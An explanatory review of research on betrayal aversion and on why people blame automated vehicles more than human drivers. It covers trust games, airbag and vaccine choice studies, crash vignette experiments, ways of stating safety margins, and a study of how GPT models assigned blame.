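# Betrayal aversion and the extra safety demanded of machines

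## What betrayal aversion is and how a safety margin is measured

Betrayal aversion is a stronger dislike of a harm, or the risk of it, when it comes from someone or something trusted to protect or to act fairly. Psychologists and economists first studied it in dealings between people and in safety products such as smoke alarms and vaccines. It is now one of several explanations for why many people react more strongly to harm from an automated system than to the same harm from a person, and why many say a machine must be a good deal safer than a human before they would accept it. The safety margin is how much safer they say it must be. Most of the evidence concerns automated vehicles, which drive themselves for all or part of a trip. A vehicle is "driverless" when no human is responsible for driving.

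In a vignette experiment, randomly assigned groups read versions of a story that differ in one detail. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) gave American trial judges a story about a taxi that hits a jaywalking woman. She glances at her phone to check that her daughter has got home from school. A flash of light off a mirrored building makes the road look clear, and the taxi drives into her without braking. She suffers a badly sprained ankle, bruises and cuts, and sues the taxi company. In one version, the flash fooled a human driver. In the other, the taxi was driverless and the flash fooled its sensors. Both versions named the same company as defendant and stated that its self-driving and human-driven cars have similar accident rates. The judges had to divide responsibility between the woman and the company.

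Anyone who reacts differently to the two versions needs a reason that still holds under those stipulations. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Rachlinski and Wistrich quote, has suggested that we may forgive a human driver for a bad split-second decision, but programmers have time to get it right and so bear more responsibility. Software faults also repeat. A sensor that mistakes glare for open road will probably do so in every taxi of the same model, while one driver being dazzled is little evidence that the next will be. That would matter a great deal for a recall, but it matters less for blame in this case because the accident rates already include whatever faults the cars share.

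Rachlinski and Wistrich also list influences that are harder to defend as reasons, such as unease about anything new or unnatural and how easily people recall a much-reported robot crash. Their list also includes betrayal aversion. If people expect driverless cars to be safer, a crash may feel like a broken promise.

### A feeling, a choice and a judgment

Economists infer betrayal aversion from the risks people will take. In the trust game used in *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008), a player can take 10 points for certain or leave the outcome to a partner. A trustworthy partner gives each of them 15 points, while an untrustworthy one takes 22 and leaves the player 8. The player states the lowest chance of meeting a trustworthy partner at which they would take the gamble. Another group plays with the same payoffs for player and partner, but a random draw decides the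 outcome. Someone who cared only about their own expected points would accept a chance of 2 in 7, about 29%, in either game. Players in six countries generally wanted better odds when a person decided. A bad draw leaves the player with the same 8 points as an untrustworthy partner, but nobody chose that outcome, so the gap between the two groups' answers measures betrayal aversion.

The emotion shows more directly in choices about safety products. People will accept less protection overall to avoid a tiny chance that the product itself harms them. Koehler and Gershoff found in *Safety First?* that this tendency weakened when they added positive imagery or had people choose for someone else.

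Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm that performs at least as well as a person. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, give the example of a passenger who would happily ride with a taxi driver 50% safer than average but is unhappy to ride in an automated vehicle that is just as safe. Nobody has been harmed or broken a promise in this example. The passenger is choosing whom to rely on, and may doubt the machine's ability or simply dislike handing over to it. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separated those two sources and found no aversion when people evaluated answers to economic questions from humans and algorithms. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) notes that researchers now dispute whether people are hesitant about machine decisions by default.

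Blame asymmetry is a difference in how much a machine and a person are blamed or punished for the same act and the same harm. For example, a judge might assign a taxi company 60% of the responsibility for a crash when a person drove and 70% when software did. That judge might still ride in driverless taxis every day and feel no betrayal over the crash.

People can even choose the opposite of what the feeling would suggest. In an experiment for the doctoral dissertation *A Jagged Little Pill*, Kormylo (2023) had 275 online participants play a 40-round investment game in which they could decide for themselves or use an adviser. The same algorithm generated the advice whether the adviser appeared as a person or as software. Some participants were warned that the adviser might occasionally make a self-interested decision on their behalf, and others that an accidental error might occur. The warning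 about self-interest cut use of the human adviser by about 16%, while the warning about error made no detectable difference. Neither warning reduced use of the software adviser. The study later appeared in a journal as *Till Tech Do Us Part*.

Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025), in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, got a similar result from a trust game in which the partner was either a human or a machine that reproduced human choices with the same probability. Participants trusted the humans less, and face-reading software detected more anger toward the humans. If betrayal aversion applied only to those who might let a person down on purpose, it would favor machines, so using it to explain harsher treatment of a driverless car requires a further argument.

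### Whether a machine can betray anyone

Most definitions of betrayal make that step difficult. In *The Things We Do to Each Other*, Lalot, Bertram and colleagues (2026) report that betrayal is commonly defined as a voluntary violation of expectations that both parties know to be pivotal. A sensor blinded by glare does nothing voluntarily. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) take up the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between disappointment, where an expectation fails, and betrayal, which in their account also requires self-interest and an intention to harm. They conclude that a robot can disappoint but, strictly speaking, cannot betray.

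This rests on a distinction between trust and reliance. *Data over dialogue* (2025) sets out the philosopher Richard Holton's account, in which trusting someone means relying on them with a readiness to feel betrayed if they fail and grateful if they come through. People rely on a car battery without that readiness, so when it dies they feel annoyed rather than betrayed. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) tie honesty to trust and therefore apply the concept only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons.

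Some philosophers resist limiting betrayal to people. *Contextual Trust* (2023) describes C. Thi Nguyen's view that to trust something is to stop questioning it, and that people can therefore speak of betrayal by a musical instrument or by the ground under their feet. Lalot and colleagues define betrayal by how it seems to the people involved and allow it to be unintentional, though they still require "a trusted other." Wacquez and colleagues grant that people project expectations onto robots and may respond to a robot's breach of them much as they would to a person's.

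People do not always see a machine's breach of trust as a betrayal. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) presented a scenario written as a betrayal, in which an AI reveals after many years that it uses a person's information to improve itself and increase profit. Fifteen respondents (54%) had mixed feelings, six judged the behavior good and six judged it bad. None of them mentioned disloyalty, and some thought the user should have known better. The sample was small and the harm was to privacy, so the result may not apply to crashes.

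A simpler answer is that the feeling is directed at humans. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that dealings between people and machines always involve a third actor, the machine's developers. Developers can make promises and break them. Shariff and colleagues describe deaths in Uber and Tesla crashes as an apparent betrayal of the industry's often-repeated promises of safety. On this view, the injured woman can reasonably resent a firm that vouched for the taxi, and her resentment should grow with how much the firm promised. Algorithm aversion does not predict this link between promises and resentment.

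### Ways of stating a safety margin

Suppose humans have h crashes per million miles and a machine has m. If the machine is k times as safe, then m = h/k, and the share of crashes it avoids is

1 − m/h = 1 − 1/k.

In the other direction, a machine with a share r fewer crashes is 1/(1 − r) times as safe.

| Times as safe as the human benchmark | Fewer crashes | Crashes left for every 100 by humans |
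|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 10% | 90 |
| 2 | 50% | 50 |
| 4 | 75% | 25 |
| 5 | 80% | 20 |
| 10 | 90% | 10 |

Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a survey in which people demanded that machines be "four to five times as safe," which means 75 to 80% fewer crashes. Multiples exaggerate differences at the top of the scale. Going from equal safety to twice as safe prevents 50 of every 100 crashes, while going from four to five times as safe prevents only five more.

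"Percent safer" is a looser expression. In their first survey, Shariff and colleagues explained that a car 50% safer than the average driver would avoid half the accidents, which agrees with the table. In the second, they used lifetime risk as an example. If the average driver has a 1 in 600 chance of dying in a crash, a car that is 10% safer lowers it to 1 in 660, and a car that is 50% safer lowers it to 1 in 1,200. These figures follow two different rules. A risk of 1 in 660 means the car is 1.1 times as safe, with 9% fewer deaths. By that rule, a car that is 50% safer would lower the risk by a third, to 1 in 900, rather than by half, to 1 in 1,200.

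Respondents to the second survey used yet another scale, naming the percentage of American drivers that the car would have to be safer than. This percentage ranks the car against drivers, and the crash rate it implies depends on how unevenly crashes are distributed among them. Suppose four equal groups of drivers all drive the same distance and have 2, 3, 4 and 11 crashes per million miles, for an average of 5. A machine with 2.5 crashes per million miles has 50% fewer than average and is safer than 75% of these drivers. A machine with 1.25 has 75% fewer than average and is safer than all of them. A machine with 4.5 has 10% fewer than average but is more dangerous than 75% of the drivers.

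Shariff and colleagues adopted the ranking partly because they suspected that many people in the first survey had read the accident scale as a ranking anyway. If so, an answer of 75 could mean a machine with half the average crash rate or a quarter of it, and there would be no way to tell which from the data.

### The human benchmark

Each of these figures also needs a human benchmark to compare the machine with. The usual choice is the average driver. This benchmark is lenient because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, but it suits questions of public health, since machines that took over all driving would replace those people too. A sober, attentive driver is a stricter benchmark. If such drivers crash a third less often than average, a machine with 50% fewer crashes than the average driver has only 25% fewer than they do, and a machine with 20%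 fewer than average is more dangerous than they are.

People deciding whether to ride may compare the machine with themselves, and most people rate themselves above average, a tendency called the better-than-average effect. In Shariff and colleagues' first survey, the median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In the second, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. The first kind of answer is not obviously wrong, because a few very dangerous drivers can make most people safer than average, as in the invented population. The second kind cannot be right for most people, since only half of drivers can be in the safer half.

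To someone who believes the 66% figure applies to them, a machine with half the average crash rate looks about 47% more dangerous than their own driving. It would have to be nearly three times as safe as the average driver to seem as safe as they are. People can therefore state a high margin without disliking machines. To separate this effect from dislike of machines, Shariff and colleagues asked half of each sample about a human ride-share driver instead. The safety people require of that driver is what they want from any stranger at the wheel, and only what they require of a machine beyond that has to do with it being a machine.

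Shared control, in which a person and a machine can both act to prevent the same harm, makes the comparison even harder. The crash record of a car with a supervising driver reflects the actions of both the driver and the machine, so it doesn't give a separate crash rate for the machine.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Trust games involve real money and hold odds and payoffs fixed, so they can show that people mind who or what decides. But they involve no injuries or blame, and even their central comparison, between a person and a random draw, is open to doubt. *What you don't know won't hurt you* notes that loss aversion, a stronger response to losses than to equal gains, could contribute to the gap between the two.

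Vignette experiments are the natural test for blame asymmetry because random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between groups to the detail they changed. But readers may interpret that detail in different ways. "Self-driving" may make them think of a rich manufacturer, an untested product or a film about killer robots, and any of these could lead to the same harsher verdict on the driverless taxi. An experimenter who wants to show that betrayal is the cause therefore has to vary the promise of safety as well as the driver.

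Surveys estimate the safety margin people demand, subject to the problems with scales and benchmarks, but respondents face no consequences for demanding a large one. Shariff and colleagues warn that actual behavior could differ substantially from answers about hypothetical cars, and mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who relaxed soon after getting in. Early passengers could not check a stated margin anyway, because measuring how much safer a car is takes billions of miles of driving, and more when the improvement is small.

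Verdicts, suspensions and ridership after real crashes show how people act when something is at stake. They bear most directly on the de facto safety target, the level developers must reach in practice to avoid rejection, suspension or ruinous liability, whatever the law requires. But no real crash can be compared with an identical one in which a human was driving, and a large award against a robotaxi company may reflect the company's wealth as much as anyone's sense of betrayal.

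## Experiments on betrayal by safety devices and by people

### Alarms, airbags and vaccines

The idea that a product can betray its owner goes back to five studies that Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff published in 2003. In one study, which involved no product, participants reacted more strongly to a burglary by a security guard than to one by a thief. The owner loses the same goods either way, but the guard had a duty to protect them.

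In another study, undergraduates considered a fire started by a defective product and decided on punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. According to Rachlinski and Wistrich, the students awarded punitive damages more often and in larger amounts when the product was a fire alarm than when it was a refrigerator. They may have felt that the alarm's maker had broken a promise to protect people from fire. They may also have reasoned that a fire safety company should understand fire hazards better than a refrigerator maker, and so must have been more careless. This second explanation makes it harder to attribute the result to betrayal alone.

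Koehler and Gershoff also studied people's feelings about an exploding airbag. They concluded that the negative emotions accompanying broken trust came from a sense that the social order was breaking down. This conclusion is based on correlations among people's answers, so the distress could just as well have caused that sense of breakdown.

The last study examined choice instead of punishment. Participants compared two equally priced cars. In a serious crash, drivers of Car A had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of Car B had a 1% chance, plus a 1 in 10,000 chance (0.01%) that the airbag itself would kill them. Most people chose Car A, the more dangerous option. Results were similar for smoke alarms and vaccines, and overall more than two-thirds of participants chose the more dangerous option. When a control version offered a 2% risk or a 1.01% risk, people picked the 1.01%,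 so they could tell which number was smaller. But the control gave the smaller risk as a single figure, while the airbag version listed an extra way to die, and some people may dislike a second hazard whatever its source.

The Skeptical OB's blog post *Vaccination and betrayal aversion* (2011) quotes the wording of a later version of the experiment that used smoke alarms. Participants chose between two apartments. If a fire broke out at night, the chance of dying was 2% in the apartment with Alarm One and 1% in the apartment with Alarm Two. However, Alarm Two's wiring sometimes caused electrical fires, which added 0.01% to the risk of dying in a nighttime fire. Most participants chose Alarm One. The wording is a little awkward, because an alarm that starts fires changes how often fires happen as well as how many people die in them. Participants who noticed this might have suspected that 0.01%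 understated the problem.

### A weight of one hundred

A vaccine version of the choice shows how strong the preference has to be. Suppose that people given Vaccine A have a 2% chance of dying from a disease. People given Vaccine B have a 1% chance of dying from it and a 0.01% chance of dying from the vaccine. Let a death caused by the vaccine count w times as much as a death from the disease. Someone who weighs up the two risks in this way will choose A only if

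2 < 1 + 0.01w, that is, if w > (2 − 1)/0.01 = 100.

In a group of 10,000 people, 200 die from the disease if everyone gets Vaccine A. If everyone gets Vaccine B, 100 die from the disease and one dies from the vaccine. Choosing A means accepting 100 more deaths from the disease to avoid one death from the vaccine.

The calculation assumes that the outcomes are equally bad. If a vaccine's failure to protect meant a week in bed and the harm it caused meant death, it would not be surprising for people to give that harm a hundred times the weight. Koehler and Gershoff also think the preference can be reasonable, because a betrayal does damage beyond the death.

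Even with equal outcomes, it isn't clear that people have a weight of 100, or any fixed weight. People with a fixed weight would respond to the size of the risk. If Vaccine B killed one person in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, choosing A would require a weight above 1,000, so anyone with a weight between 100 and 1,000 should switch to B. Someone who refuses any vaccine that can kill would stay with A however small the risk became. Both would choose A at the original risk, so that choice doesn't show whether a person has a fixed weight or refuses any such vaccine.

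In 2011 Koehler and Gershoff reported five more studies, on what weakens the preference for the less safe product. Positive imagery, choosing for someone else, and a visual display of the risks all moved people toward the safer product. The effect of the visual display suggests that some of the original preference came from difficulty in grasping how small 0.01% is. The preference also weakened when the product caused harm by omission rather than action, and in the fifth study it was related to how intuitively a person thinks.

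The difference between action and omission matters for cars. An automated vehicle can harm a pedestrian by action, if it suddenly steers into them, or by omission, if it fails to brake. If the product result carries over, people should react more strongly to the swerve, even if the injuries are the same.

Betrayal aversion was weaker when people chose for someone else, so it should also be weaker when parents decide whether to vaccinate a child. This complicates The Skeptical OB's use of betrayal aversion to explain why some parents refuse childhood vaccines. Perhaps a parent's choice for a child feels more like a choice for oneself than the study's choice for another person did, though a regulator's choice for the public probably doesn't.

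*Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) comes closer to real decisions about vaccines. It reports a preregistered vignette experiment with 888 US residents in March 2021, early in the Covid vaccination campaign. Over a third of participants were classed as betrayal averse. The prospect of betrayal lowered vaccine acceptance by 8% to 26%, depending on the source of the betrayal, with the largest drops when the risk was attributed to scientists or the government. Existing questionnaires on vaccine hesitancy did not detect this aversion.

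That experiment supports the general finding with a different method, but the effect is smaller than the two-thirds majority found in 2003 would suggest. It also shows that the people behind a product matter, since participants cared who had let them down even though a vaccine itself has no intentions.

### The price of trusting a stranger

The choices about safety products were hypothetical, but economists used real money in their experiments. Bohnet and colleagues use the term "minimum acceptable probability" for the lowest odds of a good outcome that a player in their trust game will accept before taking a chance on a partner.

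The partners say at the same time whether they would be trustworthy, and the experimenters calculate the share who would. If this share is at least as high as the player's stated minimum, the gamble goes ahead with the partner already assigned to that player. Otherwise both get 10 points. Under this rule, players do best by stating their true minimum. A player who would accept a 40% chance but asks for 55% misses a gamble they wanted if 46% of partners turn out to be trustworthy. A player who asks for too little may have to take a gamble they didn't want.

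The same rule applies in the comparison game, where the random draw is a colored marble. Bohnet and colleagues used data from 833 students, each of whom played only one game. The table gives the average minimum in each country and the share of partners who were trustworthy.

| Country | Minimum when a partner decides | Minimum when a marble decides | Gap (percentage points) | Trustworthy partners |
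|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 72% | 47% | 25 | 32% |
| United States | 54% | 32% | 22 | 29% |
| Turkey | 49% | 33% | 16 | 46% |
| Switzerland | 51% | 40% | 11 | 28% |
| China | 58% | 49% | 9 | 29% |
| Brazil | 51% | 43% | 8 | 35% |
| All six | 55% | 40% | 15 | |

In Turkey, 46% of partners were trustworthy, so the gamble was worth about 11.2 points on average, against 10 for playing safe. A player with the average Turkish minimums would have accepted those odds if a marble draw decided the outcome but refused them if a person did, so betrayal aversion would have lost that player about 1.2 points on average.

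The gap has the same sign in all six countries but is statistically significant in only four, and in Switzerland only at the lenient 10% level in the simplest test. The groups were small, and even in Brazil, which had the most players, answers varied so widely that the true gap could be zero or match the 15 points found overall. There is good evidence that these students as a whole are averse to betrayal, but the evidence on how much the aversion differs between countries is weak.

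Bohnet and colleagues also tested whether envy could explain their results. An untrustworthy partner gets 22 points while the player gets 8, and players might dislike that inequality however it arises. Another game kept the marble but removed the partner. If the partner's 22 points had bothered players, they would have asked for better odds when there was a partner. They asked for slightly worse odds with a partner (40%) than without one (45%), and the difference was not significant.

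The minimums can also be turned into a cost of betrayal. Set the value of receiving 15 points at 1 and the value of an unlucky 8 points at 0. Let s be the value of the certain 10 points, and let −b be the value of 8 points that result from betrayal. With a marble, the minimum is just s. With a partner, the minimum p has to satisfy

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−b) = s, so p = (s + b)/(1 + b).

The overall averages, 0.55 for p and 0.40 for s, give b = 0.15/0.45, or about a third. Measured from the good outcome, losing through betrayal is therefore about 1.33 times as bad as losing through bad luck.

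A weight of 1.33 is far below 100. The two figures come from different tasks, the first involving small sums of real money at middling odds and the second involving imagined deaths at tiny odds. But the difference greatly affects the safety margin. If people count each injury by a machine as w injuries by a human driver, they will accept the machine once it is w times as safe. A weight of 1.33 therefore requires only 25% fewer injuries, while a weight of 100 requires 99% fewer. The "four to five times as safe" that Rachlinski and Wistrich cite lies between them.

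In the product studies, the extra weight also applies only to harm that the device itself causes. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes and a machine has 50 over the same distance. In 49 of its crashes, the machine fails to avoid somebody else's mistake, and in the other it swerves off an empty road. If that one crash counts as 100, the machine's total is 149, which is worse than the human total of 100. A person with these preferences would reject a machine that crashes half as often, and would want the unprovoked swerves fixed first.

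### Losses, unknown odds and unwelcome knowledge

Critics of the trust game have offered explanations that don't involve betrayal. One is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds. A player may feel less able to judge the odds with a roomful of strangers than with a bowl of marbles. Bohnet and colleagues reply that this shouldn't affect the answers, because players name the odds they would accept, and the true odds, which are unknown in both games, only determine whether the gamble goes ahead. This is correct for players who reason as the procedure intends. Every player had to pass a quiz on the rules, which helps, but someone who expects strangers to behave badly could still let that expectation influence an answer meant to reflect only their preferences.

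*What you don't know won't hurt you* points out that loss aversion might also explain the gap. The bad outcome is 8 points in both games, so an ordinary dislike of losses should raise both minimums equally. Loss aversion could produce a gap only if players measured the loss from a different starting point in each game. Someone who thinks a decent partner owes them 15 points might see 8 from a partner as a loss of 7, but 8 from a marble as a loss of 2 compared with the safe option. It is hard to say whether such a person is averse to losses or to betrayal, because feeling owed something is a large part of feeling betrayed.

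Aimone and Houser (2011), in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, describe a cleaner test. An investor can split $10 evenly with a partner, the trustee, or trust the trustee with the money, which then becomes $30. The trustee can either give each of them $15 or keep $28 and leave the investor $2. In the basic game, 65.4% of investors trusted their trustee.

In another version, a computer paid the investors who trusted by drawing at random from all the trustees' decisions. A payment of $2 still meant that some trustee had been greedy, but the investor could no longer tell whether it was their own partner. Trust rose to 92.0%. When investors could choose between the two methods of payment, all of them took the gamble.

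Loss aversion and ambiguity do little to explain the difference, since the sums and the pool of decisions behind them were the same. *What you don’t know won’t hurt you*, Aimone and Houser's full account of this work, reports that the possibility of learning of a betrayal reduced investment by about a third. Aimone and Houser acknowledge that the experiment doesn't separate a dislike of being betrayed from a dislike of finding out, because an investor paid from the pool is spared both.

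The aversion has a useful side. In the earlier versions, trustees didn't know that investors might be shielded, and 66.3% of them betrayed. Aimone and Houser then ran the shielded version with all the players in one room, where they heard both sets of instructions. Once trustees knew that their partner would never find out, 85.3% betrayed. The average return from trusting fell from $6.38 to $3.91, which was less than the safe $5. Investors seem to have expected this, because only 58.8% trusted.

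Aimone and Houser conclude that trustees restrain their greed partly to spare their partner's feelings, and that groups containing betrayal-averse people therefore deal more honestly. The result fits that account, but trustees in the shielded version also knew that, because of the pool, their greed would probably hurt someone other than the partner who trusted them. This may make it easier to be greedy regardless of anyone's feelings. In a later experiment, *Harnessing the Benefits of Betrayal Aversion*, Aimone and Houser found that letting people choose not to learn painful facts preserves some of both benefits.

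Few people injured by a car could use that option. The lesson about incentives may carry over better. The company that writes a car's software might behave more considerately because a passenger would feel betrayed by the software, although the software itself won't.

Two other papers raise doubts about what the trust game measures. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) found that people's general attitudes to risk cannot explain their decisions in trust games. They contrasted betrayal aversion with "principled trustfulness", the rival idea that people trust partly as a matter of principle. If both motives are at work, the gap between people's choices with a partner and with a marble would understate how much they dislike betrayal, because a feeling that they ought to trust a stranger would partly offset it. Few people are likely to feel that they ought to trust a machine.

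Cubitt (2017) tested how different measures of betrayal aversion relate to conditional cooperation, the habit of contributing to a common fund if others do. Betrayal aversion correlated strongly with conditional cooperation when it was measured with scenarios, but not when it was measured the standard way. If both methods measured the same trait, the correlation should have appeared with both. This result, along with the difference between weights of 1.33 and 100, is a reason to doubt that a person's behavior in a trust game is a good predictor of how they would react to a dangerous airbag.

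### When the trusted party is a machine

In one part of their games, Bohnet and colleagues used marbles and Aimone and Houser used a computer to produce a random outcome, so nobody could betray the player. Taken at face value, their results imply that people should take a risk on a machine more readily than on a person.

The experiments with machine partners by Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo and by Kormylo have results in the same direction, but neither isolates betrayal by a machine. To do that, an experimenter would have to compare a machine partner with a lottery at the same odds. If people demanded better odds from the machine, that would suggest they were bothered by something about having it decide, whereas demanding the same odds would suggest they were treating it as another lottery. A partner that copies human choices at a fixed rate, like the machine Delle Foglie and colleagues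 used, is already very close to a lottery, so it is a poor stand-in for a system that a company has built and sold to look after someone.

In a better game, a company would own the machine and could receive the 22 points whenever the machine left the player with 8. In half of the games, the company could promise beforehand that the machine would split the points fairly. Any extra caution about the machine without a promise would be a reaction to the machine or to the company's interest in the outcome. If the promise made players angrier when they got 8 points, that would be much better evidence of betrayal, and the company would be the likely target of their anger.

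Koehler and Gershoff's alarms and airbags are closer to an automated vehicle in one respect, because people rely on them for protection and they can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. Rachlinski and Wistrich give the Boeing 737 Max as a real example. An automatic system designed to make the airliner safer malfunctioned and repeatedly forced one of these planes down while the pilots tried to pull it up, and all 189 people on board died. They quote a newspaper columnist who found it most agonizing that "the killer was supposed to save lives." The example illustrates the feeling of betrayal but doesn't measure it, because a crash that kills 189 people will cause outrage whatever the failed part was for.

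A car is also less obviously a safety device than an alarm, because people buy an alarm only for protection but take a taxi to get somewhere. A driverless taxi may be closer to the fire alarm or to the refrigerator, depending on what its maker has promised. An experimenter could test this by describing the same software to some people as a safety system and to others as a convenience, then telling both groups that it caused the same crash. If people are harsher on machines because they feel betrayed, those told it was a safety system should punish the company more.

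## Experiments that find more blame for machines

### One crash, two drivers

Most experiments on blame for machines leave the maker's promises out of the story and change only whether a human or a machine was driving. In a typical story, a supermarket chain's vehicle is driving in cold, windy weather when another vehicle suddenly changes lanes. The supermarket's vehicle swerves, goes out of control and kills a pedestrian on the sidewalk. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, told some participants that a human was driving and others that the vehicle was fully automated. They asked how much blame the driver or the automated system deserved.

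The experiment randomly assigned people to read one of two versions, and the weather, the other vehicle and the death were the same in both. But the driver was not quite the only difference, because people who judged the automated vehicle read a description of such vehicles beforehand.

### Easy, novel and difficult situations

People might excuse a driver for failing at something hard, and different things are hard for humans and machines. If a drunk person jumps in front of a car, a human driver has almost no time to react, but a computer may react fast enough. A human can easily pass a stationary vehicle by illegally crossing the central line, but software that has never encountered the problem could fail. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) reasoned that people would therefore judge machines more harshly in complex situations that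 call for fast calculation, and more leniently in novel ones.

In the first study, 198 people each read six stories in which a human or automated driver's mistake led to a crash in a simple or complex situation. Participants rated blame and causal responsibility on a scale up to 100. They blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, and blamed both more for mistakes in simple situations. The second study, with 317 people and five stories each, added novel situations. Average blame across both kinds of driver was about 73 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants again blamed automated vehicles more overall, even in the novel situations, where they had a reason to judge them less harshly.

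However, the second study was inconclusive for simple situations, so the abstract's claim that people blamed automated vehicles more "regardless" is slightly too strong. Blame depended on the scenario in other experiments too. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues found that people blamed the automated vehicle more in five scenarios and less in a sixth.

Franklin and colleagues show the average blame for each driver only in charts, but the size of the gap can be roughly estimated from their test statistics. The usual measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. For N people in two equal groups, d is about 2√(F/N), where F is the test statistic for the difference. The article gives F as 5.82 in the text and 6.17 in a caption for the first study, and as 7.81 and 4.99 for the second. These values put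 d between 0.25 and 0.35. If d is 0.3, a random person who judged the machine would give more blame than a random person who judged the human about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

Franklin and colleagues argue that even a small gap in blame could have large effects. Journalists who blame machines slightly more would write articles that lean against the machine, and people who adopt the majority view around them would turn that slight lean into a settled opinion. This is a guess about how opinions spread, since their participants answered alone after reading neutral descriptions.

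Participants also rated the same situation as more difficult and more novel when a machine was driving, so the extra blame can't have come from thinking that machines had an easier task.

### Blame, feeling and compensation

Liu, Du and Xu (2019), in *Machines versus humans*, found that people judged a crash as worse when it involved a self-driving car, even if the car was not at fault. Liu and Du (2022) studied shared control in *Blame attribution asymmetry in human-automation cooperation*. In their four experiments, either the human driver or the automated driving system of a semi-automated car caused a crash. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants assigned more blame and responsibility when the automation caused the crash. They also found such a crash less acceptable, wanted more compensation for the victim,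 and judged it more severe whether the victim was injured or killed.

The compensation result is odd because compensation is supposed to depend on the victim's loss, which was the same in both versions. Participants may have felt that the loss was greater, or used compensation to punish the manufacturer. They may also have assumed that a manufacturer can afford more than a driver can. A court would distinguish these reasons, only the first of which concerns the victim.

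Liu and Du traced the difference in blame to negative feeling. In one of their experiments, 325 Chinese participants read a news report of a crash that killed a pedestrian, then rated their negative feeling, the blame and the causal responsibility from 1 to 10. In November 2023, Chu and colleagues asked 259 Chinese participants the same three questions about the supermarket vehicle.

| Experiment | Rating | Machine | Human | d |
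|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Du | Blame | 7.92 | 7.42 | 0.27 |
| Liu and Du | Causal responsibility | 7.90 | 7.22 | 0.36 |
| Liu and Du | Negative feeling | 7.81 | 7.04 | 0.42 |
| Chu and colleagues | Blame | 6.73 | 5.24 | 0.59 |
| Chu and colleagues | Causal responsibility | 6.82 | 6.08 | 0.30 |
| Chu and colleagues | Negative feeling | 7.38 | 7.43 | −0.02 |

In Liu and Du's experiment, whether a machine or a human caused the crash affected people's feelings more than their blame. This fits Liu and Du's explanation that people consult their feelings when they judge, and that a crash caused by a machine feels worse. But the same people gave all three answers about the same crash, so those who already blamed the machine may have reported worse feelings as a result. To show that feelings come first, an experimenter would have to change them directly, for instance by calming half the readers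 before they judged.

This explanation fits the supermarket crash less well, because the gap in blame was about three times as large in points even though the two groups felt equally bad. In *Blame games*, a separate experiment with 250 participants, human errors caused stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether the error was minor or severe. Stronger negative feelings may add to the blame for some crashes, but people can blame a machine more than a human without them.

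### When the driver was unlucky

The supermarket vehicle was reacting to someone else's sudden lane change, while the driver or system in Liu and Du's report caused the crash. Average blame was lower in the supermarket experiment, by 2.2 points for the human but only 1.2 for the machine. The comparison is loose because the samples and stories differ, but it suggests that people excuse bad luck more readily in a human than in a machine.

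Earlier American experiments by Hidalgo and colleagues (2021), reported in *How Humans Judge Machines*, had similar results. Chu and colleagues describe the driving stories as involving a pedestrian or a dog running in front of the car, or a falling tree. Participants judged the driverless car's action more harmful, less morally right and more intentional than the human's, and held the car more responsible. It is strange to see more intention in a car reacting to a falling tree. Perhaps people are thinking of the programmers, who, as Patrick Lin suggested, had time to decide.

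The first of two experiments in *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023), by German researchers, ruled out driver error. Its 360 participants judged crashes on a single-lane road where the driver could neither brake nor swerve in time. The driver could only hit an obstacle, killing the person inside, or hit one, two or five pedestrians. Each participant made 24 judgments on a scale from 1 ("very reprehensible") to 6 ("very justifiable"). They rated actions as more justifiable when more people survived, whoever was driving, so they seem to have applied the same rule about saving lives to humans and machines. But they found each choice less justifiable when an autonomous vehicle made it than when a human did.

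People also assign extra responsibility to users of driverless cars. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants on a crash that injures a pedestrian. Participants judged the owner of a private driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi or a passenger in an ordinary taxi. They gave more responsibility to the owner and the driverless taxi passenger than to the ordinary taxi passenger, although none of the three controlled the driving. The result held in China and South Korea, and whether or not the person was in the vehicle at the time.

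Zhai and colleagues found that this was related to foresight. Participants expected people in driverless cars to foresee the possible consequences of using one, but did not think they had more control. If people expect machines to fail, choosing one can look like taking a risk with other people's safety. Another possibility is that people blame the passenger in an ordinary taxi less because they can also blame the driver.

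### Who or what the question names

Liu and Du asked one group how much to blame "the driver" and the other how much to blame "the automated driving system and its manufacturer." Chu and colleagues kept this wording. So the experiments compare one person with a machine and a company together, and participants may have meant some of the extra blame for the company. The human in the supermarket story also worked for a company, but the question about him did not mention the company.

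Chu and colleagues also asked their questions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, language models then available in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Both gave more blame to the automated vehicle in the supermarket story. GPT-4's average ratings were 6.72 for the machine and 3.80 for the human, a gap about twice that among human participants. The effect size (d = 3.05) is so large mainly because GPT-4's answers varied little from chat to chat. In Liu and Du's older crash scenario, GPT-4 blamed the machine more, but GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

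Chu and colleagues collected these results in 2023, and OpenAI has since released several generations of newer models. Two of OpenAI's models already gave different results on one of the crashes, so there is little reason to assume that later models show the same pattern.

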